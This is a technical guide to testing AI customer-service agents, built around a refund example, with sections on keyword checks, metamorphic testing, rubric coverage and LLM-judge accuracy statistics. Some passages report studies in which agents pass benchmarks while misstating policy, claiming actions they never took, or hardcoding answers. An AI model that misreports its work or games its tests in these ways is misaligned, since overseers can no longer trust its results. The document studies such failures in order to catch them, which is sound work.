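Keyword checks fail on negation and paraphrase. If a system should refuse a refund, an assertion that forbids the word "refund" rejects the correct reply "A refund is not possible", because negation reverses the meaning of a sentence without removing the keyword. Forbidding "refund approved" instead fixes that case, but "I've sent the 80 euros back to your card" still passes because it grants the refund in different words.

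Adding more phrases to the list doesn't solve the problem. If a test author adds "voucher" to the accepted phrases for store credit, the check will also accept "we don't offer vouchers". In Apache Magpie's example, the check for whether an output mentions security looks for the word "security", so "I did not look at security" would pass.

Some tests include a rule for negation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) search agents' messages for admissions that they copied an answer or typed it in by hand. Their "negation guard" keeps the program from counting "I will not hardcode this" as an admission. Even so, they never find a run at fault on a matched phrase alone, and require evidence that the agent did not compute the value. This caution is sensible because negation is hard to capture in rules. For example, "I don't see why not, your refund is on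 its way" contains two negative words but grants the refund.

String checks work well when the text they look for has only one form, such as an order number, a legally required sentence or the name of a competitor that the agent must never mention. Checking whether a reply offers store credit, in any wording, usually needs a judge because it depends on meaning.

### Relations between runs

Some requirements compare the outputs for two inputs. The shop knows that its decision must not depend on whether a customer is named Anna or Fatima, even if it doesn't know the ideal reply to her. Testing such requirements is called metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. Terragni illustrates it with squaring, where x and −x must have the same square, whatever it is.

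Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation as a condition on several inputs and their outputs that any correct system must satisfy. The tester takes a source input, changes it in a chosen way to get a follow-up input, runs the system on both and checks the condition. For the customer's name, the relation is

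decision(f(x₁)) = decision(f(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ differ only in the name. If a deterministic system violates the relation, it has a fault, even if nobody knows which of the two outputs is wrong. CheckList's swaps of place names tested a relation of this kind.

With agents, it makes sense to compare the results of their actions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) pairs descriptions of a task that should lead to the same end state, such as a booked meeting, whatever the agent writes or does on the way. For the refund agent, the test software would compare the refunds and credits after each run. It could apply the same relation to every case in the suite without anyone labelling the answers.

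Consistency does not guarantee correctness, since an agent that refunds everybody treats all names equally. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) tested 36 relations on three models, with about 560,000 groups of related inputs. In roughly 27% of the groups, the relation held even though the model's answer to the source input was wrong. The name relation should therefore supplement the assertion that no refund exists.

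False alarms were common too. The relations failed in 18% of groups on average, but the researchers read more than 900 of the failures and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. In one case, a step meant to add a harmless misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" changed "capital" to "apitpul".

### Comparing pass rates instead of single runs

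A relation written as an equation between two outputs assumes that the system always gives the same answer. Suppose the refund agent refuses correctly in 90% of runs, whatever the customer's name. Two single runs will then disagree 18% of the time, so nearly one comparison in five would wrongly suggest that the agent discriminates by name. Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 groups that had failed once, and only 28% failed in all ten runs.

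For a system with random variation, the relation has to be about probabilities:

|p(A) − p(B)| ≤ δ

Here p(A) and p(B) are the pass rates with each name, and δ is the largest difference the shop will tolerate. The tester runs the case many times with each name and compares the two rates. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies this approach, called statistical metamorphic testing, to image-recognition networks whose training starts from random values.

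Counting how often paired runs disagree is a poor measure of the name's effect. If the true pass rates are 0.9 and 0.8, pairs disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, compared with 0.18 if the name has no effect and both rates are 0.9. Most of the disagreement is therefore noise, and the count doesn't show which customers the agent treats worse.

Even a real change in the answers may have nothing to do with the name, because models react to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. They then re-examined an earlier study that reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment decisions. With harmless edits as the baseline, only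 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect real bias, as it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed occupations from biographies. A team testing the refund agent should therefore include a harmless rewording as a control, and suspect the name only if changing it has a larger effect than the rewording.

Comparing many names at once can also make random variation look like discrimination. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had models decide on job applicants, loans and patients whose files differed only in the name, using six groups of names. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest group with the gap between two repeated runs. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial discrimination. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference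 between two, so nearly all of that ratio would appear without any discrimination. A fair test would compare the gap across the six groups with the gap across six batches of runs that all use the same name.

### Grading the path or the result

Test authors disagree about whether an assertion should cover how the agent reached its result. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. Suppose an agent handling a refund should check the customer's identity, look up the order and read the policy, then issue store credit and send a confirmation. The first three steps can come in any order, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 good sequences, and a test that requires one of them rejects the other five.

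Cao and colleagues make a strong case against looking only at the result. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge every transcript on six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy accurately
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
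- whether it answered the customer's questions

They call a run that passes the benchmark but fails any of these points a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when a run also had to pass all six points. Kimi's fell from 61% to 27%, which put it ahead of Mistral.

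Most of the violations were in what the agents said, so these percentages do not measure how often agents did something forbidden. Among the corrupt airline runs, breaches of policy in the agent's own decisions and actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Much of the rest was false statements about rules, prices or flights. The researchers also read all 131 of these runs and confirmed 94% to 95% as corrupt. This is good evidence that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the model missed.

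*Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The procedures include confirmations and checks after an action, so some violations may have harmed nobody.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for code checks because no judge contributed to the grades. Its agents help simulated patients get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walking frame and then ordering it. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a rule. The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or wrote something without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some runs in more than one group. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but reached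 them and followed the rules in only 52.5%.

BABA-Bench also suggests a way to settle the disagreement, since its grader checks the path without prescribing a full sequence. For each goal, a run must reach one of several acceptable end states. Before the agent takes a protected action, such as sending a patient's records to a clinic, it must have permission. Any fact it uses must come from a source it has already confirmed, and certain actions are always prohibited.

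The refund agent needs only a few such constraints:

- It never calls the refund tool for this order.
- It never issues more than 80 euros of store credit.
- It issues store credit only after a tool result has given it the purchase date.

All six good sequences satisfy these constraints. The last constraint restricts order, but only between two events. It also requires the information rather than a particular tool, so it accepts an agent that found the date in the customer's profile. A list of prohibitions covers only acts that somebody thought to forbid and that code can recognise. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of their grades because checking them would have required judgment about the transcript.

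### The code check for the refund case

An improper refund leaves its evidence in the database, so the main assertion for the refund case is an end-state query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds WHERE order_id = :order_id;
```

The assertion holds if the count is 0 at the end of the run. The query doesn't filter by amount, because an agent under pressure might refund 40 euros as a compromise, and a search for refunds of 80 euros would miss it. It doesn't filter by status either, so it also counts pending refunds. If the shop's software creates refunds in the background, the test has to wait for that work to finish before it runs the query. If the shop records store credit in the same table as refunds, the query has to exclude credit, or the test will fail runs in which the agent does what the policy allows.

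The query also returns a count of 0 if the order number contains a typo, so the test should confirm before each run that the order exists and has no refund. An agent might also issue a refund and then cancel it, leaving no row at the end. The constraint on the refund tool catches that run because the call remains in the transcript.

Neither check catches an agent that writes "your 80 euros will arrive on Friday" but calls no tool. The customer has been promised the money, yet the database looks the same as it would after a correct refusal.

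## Checking that a free-text answer covers the required concepts

A judge is needed to catch a promise that appears only in the agent's reply. A judge asked only whether a reply is good will apply its own standard, so the test writer gives it a list of ideas that a correct reply expresses. The judge decides separately whether the reply expresses each idea, regardless of wording. Concept coverage is the share of the listed ideas that the reply expresses.

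For a list of n concepts, let c(i) be 1 if the reply expresses concept i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage = Σ c(i) / n

If some concepts matter more than others, the author gives each one a weight w(i):

weighted coverage = Σ w(i) c(i) / Σ w(i)

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, credit the weighted form to ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. It gives a core finding a weight of 3 and a nice-to-have detail a weight of 1.

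### From nuggets to physicians' criteria

The method comes from research on search engines. In 2003, TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, included questions that had no single short answer. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a human assessor graded the answers. The assessor first listed "information nuggets", facts that a reader could judge as either present in an answer or not. Nuggets that a good answer must contain were marked "vital", and those that were welcome but not essential were "okay". The assessor then ticked off the nuggets in each system's answer, matching them by meaning, so an answer could contain a nugget without sharing any words with it.

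*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) turns this distinction into a score by giving vital nuggets a weight of 1 and okay nuggets 0.5. If a reply to the refund request must say that no refund is possible and that the 30-day limit has passed, those two points would each have a weight of 1, while an optional offer of store credit would have a weight of 0.5.

| The reply expresses | Equal weights | Weights of 1 and 0.5 | Required concepts only |
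|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal and the reason, but no offer | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The refusal and the offer, but no reason | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the two replies get the same score, although the second leaves out something essential. The main score in TREC's 2024 evaluation counted only vital nuggets.

Writing a nugget list by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question, so Pradeep and colleagues gave both the writing and the matching to GPT-4o. The resulting ranking of the competing systems had a correlation of 0.89 with a human-based ranking, where 1 means the same order. On single questions the average correlation was only 0.49, but it rose to 0.66 when people edited the nuggets and the model did only the matching. A test case is a single question, so it is better for a person to write or at least edit the list and leave the matching to the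 judge.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applied a similar method to medicine and added penalties. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. A GPT-4 judge decides separately, yes or no, whether an answer meets each criterion, and an answer that meets enough negative criteria scores below zero. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations and clips the average to between 0 and 1.

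Recent benchmarks have kept this design. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents can find the flaws in proposals for changes to software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Its 1,726 criteria come from the project maintainers' reviews of those proposals.

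### Writing the list

The test author first lists what the reader must know after reading a correct answer. In the refund case, the customer must know that no money is coming and why. A list copied from a good sample reply may also include an apology and thanks for waiting, which would make good replies without them fail. Microsoft recommends checking that an assertion also works on outputs that the author didn't use to draft it. A sample answer may also be wrong. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that work with patient records, has a model draft the criteria from a reference answer and instructs it to verify the answer's conclusions before repeating them.

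Each item should make one claim. "The agent says that no refund is possible because the 30-day limit has passed" makes two, so the judge has no correct verdict for a reply that refuses without giving a reason. Akyürek and colleagues also rule out overlapping criteria, because an answer would lose points twice for one mistake. If the refund list contained both "the 30-day limit has passed" and "the order is too old for a refund", a reply without a reason would fail both.

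The judge should be able to decide each item from the text in front of it. For example, "the agent says that the 30-day limit has passed" is a better item than "the agent states the correct time limit", which requires the judge to know the shop's policy. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one false. With general criteria, the result depended heavily on the judge's capability, and the gap between judges narrowed as the criteria became more specific. The most specific lists named the medical facts to check. Without those items, the share of hard pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

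An item is required if an answer can't be correct without it, and optional otherwise. The offer of store credit is optional in this list because a refusal without it is still correct, and a separate assertion already checks for the offer. Scoring required and optional items together makes the result hard to interpret, since 60% may mean that the answer lacks something essential or only something optional.

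The forbidden claims, which a correct answer never makes, come last. Wording each one as something for the judge to find ("the agent says that a refund will be issued") is probably safer than wording it as an absence ("the agent does not promise a refund"). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged, so the judge should have reversed its verdicts. The judge kept its old verdict in 83% of cases for one model's answers and in 68% for another's. A judge this insensitive to a criterion's wording could easily miss the "not" in a claim worded as an absence.

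The finished list for the refund case has four items:

| Kind | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Required | The agent says that it can't refund this order |
| Required | The agent says that the 30-day limit for refunds has passed |
| Optional | The agent offers store credit |
| Forbidden | The agent says that a refund for this order has been issued or will be issued |

The judge needs all of the agent's messages, since an agent may promise a refund in its second message and refuse in its last. It also needs the customer's messages to make sense of the replies, but it should not treat a customer's claim that "you promised me a refund" as evidence that the agent promised one.

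*Rubricon* (2026) tests a finished list by having a model write the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion. For the refund list, that might be "No refund. You're past the 30 days." The reply is curt and offers nothing, but it covers both required concepts. The team can accept this if other assertions check politeness and the offer. Otherwise, the list needs another item.

### Yes/no verdicts or partial credit

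Many graders give half a point to an answer that partly meets a criterion. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with yes/no grading in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*. Human experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and three commercial research agents each answered every question, producing 303 reports. Nine human experts and three judge models then graded the reports with the labels "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". For the yes/no version, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

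The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of it that matched the human verdicts and the share of the humans' uses that the judge matched. The judges scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with three labels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two, a gain of about 0.20.

Macro-F1 is not a rate of agreement, so the 20-point gain doesn't mean that judges agreed with humans 20 percentage points more often. Part of the gain probably comes from having fewer labels. If all labels are equally common, random guessing scores 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. Still, the middle label added little, because the three agents ranked in the same order with two labels as with three.

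Other evidence points to the middle label as a source of disagreement. Pradeep and colleagues found that human assessors chose "partial support" in 6.6% of verdicts, while GPT-4o chose it in 18.7% for the same nuggets and answers. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference verdict 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities such as helpfulness, where its misses were usually by one step. Only one question was yes/no, so the difference may be due as much to what was being judged as to the scale.

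Partial credit still separates near misses from complete failures, and graded scales can work well. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the models agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale. The study didn't test yes/no verdicts, and its raters scored whole items, such as the quality of a summary, rather than single claims.

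A graded scale suits a quality that comes in degrees, such as the clarity of an explanation. Yes/no verdicts are better for concepts, and the coverage score still gives partial credit because a reply that expresses one of two required concepts scores 0.5. If graders often want to answer "partly", the item probably contains two claims, and the author can split it.

Some graders also let the judge give no verdict. Anthropic suggests offering "Unknown" as an answer, so that the judge doesn't invent a verdict when it lacks information. The team then has to choose how to count an "Unknown". Suppose a reply expresses one required concept and the judge can't assess the other. Coverage is 1.0 if the software skips the undecided concept and 0.5 if it counts the concept as missing. This should rarely happen with a well-written list, because a concept that the judge can't find in the reply is absent.

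Sharma and colleagues also varied the wording of their criteria. Adding a few short examples in brackets raised macro-F1 by one to four points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points, probably because the rewording slightly changed what the experts meant. The first item on the refund list could include "we can't send the money back" as a bracketed example.

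### Contradictions, implications and wrong numbers

Even with a good list, some replies are hard to judge. The coverage in this table counts only the two required concepts.

| Reply | Refusal | 30-day limit | Forbidden claim | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can't refund this after 30 days, and you bought it 45 days ago. But I've made an exception, and your 80 euros are on their way." | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
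| "Refunds are only possible within 30 days, and you bought this 45 days ago." | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |
| "We can't refund this order because the 14-day limit has passed." | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| "We can't refund this order because the 30-day limit has passed. You can still claim store credit at any time in the next year." | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |

The first reply states the refusal and then takes it back. A judge that checks each concept in isolation may accept the opening words, so its instructions should specify that a concept counts only if the agent has not retracted it by the end. Forbidden claims need a stricter rule. A promise of a refund counts as a violation even if the agent later withdraws it, because the customer has already read it.

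The second reply implies the refusal. The judge should accept it, since the customer can draw only one conclusion from the two facts. "Your order is 45 days old" would not be enough, because it implies a refusal only to someone who knows the policy. A reasonable rule is to accept an implication if the reader can infer it from the reply alone.

It is not always clear whether an answer covers a concept. In TREC's 2024 evaluation, one answer said that African rulers supplied slaves to European traders for economic benefit, while the nugget on the list was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. GPT-4o graded this as "partial support". With yes/no grading, it should be a no, because "economic benefit" doesn't tell the reader about firearms.

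The third reply has the right form but the wrong number. The list names the 30 days because an item that read "the agent mentions the time limit" would accept this reply. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* has the same rule for its criteria. For example, a criterion should say that the answer cites creatinine, a blood value, as 0.9 mg/dL, not that it mentions the creatinine value. Farrow and colleagues found that wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that medical criteria caught least often, although the clinicians who reviewed such errors agreed that they mattered.

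### Why coverage misses false additions

The last reply in the table covers every required concept but gives the wrong deadline. The policy allows store credit within 60 days of purchase, so this customer has 15 days left, not a year. No concept on the list mentions the deadline, so the error doesn't change any of the verdicts. Coverage measures omissions, so an extra sentence can raise it by expressing a missing concept but can lower it only by contradicting a concept on the list.

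This also gives long answers an advantage. In Sharma and colleagues' study, longer reports from two of the three agents tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because a longer report may contain more of what the reader needs, but an agent that indiscriminately includes material will also cover more of the list.

Farrow and colleagues measured how many serious errors such lists miss. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from three medical benchmarks. A second model, which did not see the criteria, then inserted one error into each answer and changed nothing else. Two clinicians reviewed each of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of the reviews, the clinician judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Yet in all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers.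 On HealthBench, the probability that the original outscored the altered answer was 0.60, counting ties as half, where 0.50 would mean the scores carried no information about the error. Ties were also the most common result with two other judge models, which suggests that the main problem was the lists rather than the judge.

Checking for forbidden claims catches some of these errors. When the researchers added a criterion for each type of error they had inserted, the judge detected 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. It also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. This method catches only errors that somebody has anticipated, and here the researchers knew which ones to look for.

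Benchmarks usually deduct points for a forbidden claim. Sharma and colleagues add up the weights of all the criteria an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the refund list has weights of 5 and 5 for the required concepts, 2 for the offer and −5 for the forbidden claim. An agent that promises a refund, withdraws the promise, and then refuses with the reason and the offer scores (5 + 5 + 2 − 5)/12 = 0.58. An agent that only says "we can't refund this order" scores 5/12 = 0.42. The agent that made a false promise scores higher, so the shop should record the forbidden claim as a separate assertion and leave it out of the sum.

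To catch false statements that nobody predicted, the judge has to check every claim in the answer against a source. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had tied. A model split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and decided whether the evidence supported it. The model picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 89% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the criteria had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

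SLR-Eval subtracts points when an agent contradicts the maintainers' review but leaves any other extra statement unjudged, because the agent may have found a real flaw that the maintainers overlooked. This more cautious approach makes sense where no complete source of truth exists.

The refund agent is easier to check because nearly everything it may tell the customer comes from a short policy and one order record. Anthropic recommends combining coverage checks with a check that the retrieved sources support the answer's claims. The shop can give its judge the policy and the order, and ask whether they support each statement the agent made about refunds, store credit and dates. The promise of a year to claim store credit would fail that check, even though no one had put it on the list.

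## How often the judge model is wrong, and what that does to scores

Every check of free text in the refund case ends in a verdict from a judge, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. A team can measure three things about a judge:

- whether it gives the same verdict when it grades the same reply again
- whether other judge models give the same verdict
- whether qualified people give the same verdict

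Only comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts measures its accuracy. A judge that accepts every reply is perfectly consistent, and two such judges always agree, but neither will catch a reply that wrongly promises a refund.

### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance if nearly all replies deserve the same verdict. Suppose an expert on the shop's policy and a judge model each read 100 replies and decide whether the agent said the 30-day limit had passed.

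| | Expert: yes | Expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 84 | 6 |
| Judge: no | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 replies, which sounds good until one notices that a judge answering "yes" every time would agree with the expert on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed share of agreement, and c is the share expected if each grader kept the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Both graders answer "yes" 90% of the time, so c = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always answers "yes".

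If both graders had answered "yes" half the time, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Kappas from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers often use for rating scales, is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Evidence on consistency and accuracy

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measured all three properties for a coding-agent benchmark that uses expert-written yes/no criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 made 510 judgments on 30 answers and repeated each one five times. It gave the same verdict every time for all but four (99.2%). Three other judge models graded the same answers on 1,306 criteria, and the researchers compared judges' verdicts with people's on 200 gradings.

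In *SLR-Eval*, three judge models each graded every criterion three times, giving nine verdicts on each of 39,698 answer-criterion pairs. Any two verdicts on the same pair matched 94.1% of the time, and all nine matched on 85.8% of pairs. Two human reviewers also independently graded 852 criteria. For their law and finance benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues had three judge models and two experts grade answers to 101 tasks.

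| Kappa | Judge with itself | Judge with other judges | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.78–0.88 | Not reported |
| *SLR-Eval* | Not reported separately | 0.84, including repeats by the same judge | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 0.54–0.61 | 0.59 |

In the two studies that measured agreement between people, most judge models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that judge models can handle criteria of this kind, but agreement between people is a modest standard, since the reviewers in SLR-Eval disagreed on one criterion in ten. Where both reviewers agreed, the majority of the nine judge verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time, so the panel was wrong about once in 24 even on these fairly clear criteria.

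Repeatability varies a lot between judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges repeat part of their grading. On news summaries rated from 1 to 5, two runs of GPT-6 Luna gave different scores 25% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0. On yes/no medical criteria, the figures were 9% for Luna and 0% for Haiku.

A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated scores directly from the judge's token probabilities, without random sampling. On the fluency of summaries, the scores agreed with experts less than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. This may be partly because the instructions penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

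### Why a panel of judges repeats the same errors

Teams often take a majority vote among several judges. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human labels on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, in nine sets. On all seven sets that used mainly graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the people. For one set of assistant replies, weighted kappa, an agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between judges and people. Part of this gap may be because the judges and the people worked from different instructions.

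The study also included Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Majority voting can't remove an error that most of the judges share. In SLR-Eval, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised agreement with one reviewer only from 91.3% to 92.4%, and with the other from 88.5% to 89.7%.

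Judges may also differ in how strict they are. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade the same reports from three research agents. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the criteria (a kappa of 0.53) and ranked the agents in the same order. But OpenAI's agent covered 62% of the weighted criteria when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded it and 77% when Gemini 3 Flash did. A team that changed judges between releases could easily mistake such a gap for progress. Raghavendra and colleagues advise keeping the judge's version constant and comparing only scores from the same judge.

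### Clearer wording can raise agreement without raising accuracy

When judges disagree, the criterion may be unclear, so a team might rewrite it until the judges agree. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with 129,770 requests to five judges from three companies. They split each set of grading instructions into clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote those clauses, using the judges' explanations but no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

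On news summaries, the rewriting raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect on alpha, so it mattered which clauses the model rewrote. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, the gain among judges was smaller than the researchers had set in advance as meaningful, and agreement with people did not clearly improve either.

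A likely explanation is that a model can't determine which meaning the people intended without human labels. Suppose the refund list contained the item "the agent explains why it can't refund the order". One judge accepts "it's against our policy", while another requires the agent to mention the 30-day limit. Rewriting the item either way would make the judges agree, but only the shop knows which reading it wants. Disagreement between judges is useful for finding unclear items, and a person should then decide what those items mean.

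Han and Kim also found a judge whose reasoning and verdict contradicted each other. A reply was supposed to fail the criterion if it asked the user for more information. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that one reply did this and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Reading a sample of the judge's explanations, and not only its verdicts, would reveal this kind of error.

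### How judge errors change the pass rate

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so statisticians use two numbers instead. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge accepts a good output, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it rejects a bad one. The false failure rate among good outputs is 1 − Se, and the false pass rate among bad outputs is 1 − Sp. In the kappa example, agreement was 88%, but the judge accepted 84 of 90 good replies and rejected only 4 of 10 bad ones, so Se was 0.93 and Sp was 0.40.

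If the true pass rate is p, the judge accepts outputs from two sources. Good outputs make up a share p, and it accepts Se of them. Bad outputs make up 1 − p, and it wrongly accepts 1 − Sp of them. The observed pass rate is therefore

observed = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

With a fairly good judge that has Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.80, this gives:

| True pass rate | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Observed pass rate |
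|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.080 | 0.650 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.875 |

The judge's errors raise a weak agent's score and lower a strong one's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 0.80 here. The errors also shrink every difference in scores by the factor Se + Sp − 1 = 0.75, so an agent that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 appears to gain 0.225 instead of 0.30.

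The judge's errors matter even more to someone who reads the failed runs. At a true pass rate of 0.90, the judge wrongly rejects 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all runs and correctly rejects 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. So 36% of the runs it rejects are good, even though it accepts 95% of good runs.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the team knows Se and Sp, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

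An observed rate of 0.65 gives (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.60, and 0.875 gives 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula requires Se + Sp to exceed 1, meaning the judge must accept good outputs more often than bad ones.

In practice, the team has to estimate Se and Sp from outputs that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

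[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here o is the observed pass rate over n runs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people have labelled. Suppose the judge accepts 87.5% of 200 runs, and the team has 50 labels of each kind. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval is about ±0.05 around 0.875, which is a biased estimate. The correction removes the bias and moves the estimate to 0.90, but it widens the interval to about ±0.10.

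More than half of that variance comes from the estimate of Se, because most of the runs are good. Doubling the number of labelled good runs would therefore help far more than doubling the number of labelled bad runs. For a weak agent, the labelled bad runs matter more. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, estimating both error rates roughly, and then adding the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. In one of their examples (Se of 0.9, Sp of 0.7 and an observed rate of 0.3), getting the total width of the interval below 0.1 takes about 200 labels, even with unlimited runs.

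*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a study of scientific peer review, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, and the labelled set contained none of that kind, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for them. To account for uncertainty, they redrew both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time.

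### When the correction fails

The correction can produce impossible values if it relies on very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a set of films, the researchers had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. They kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

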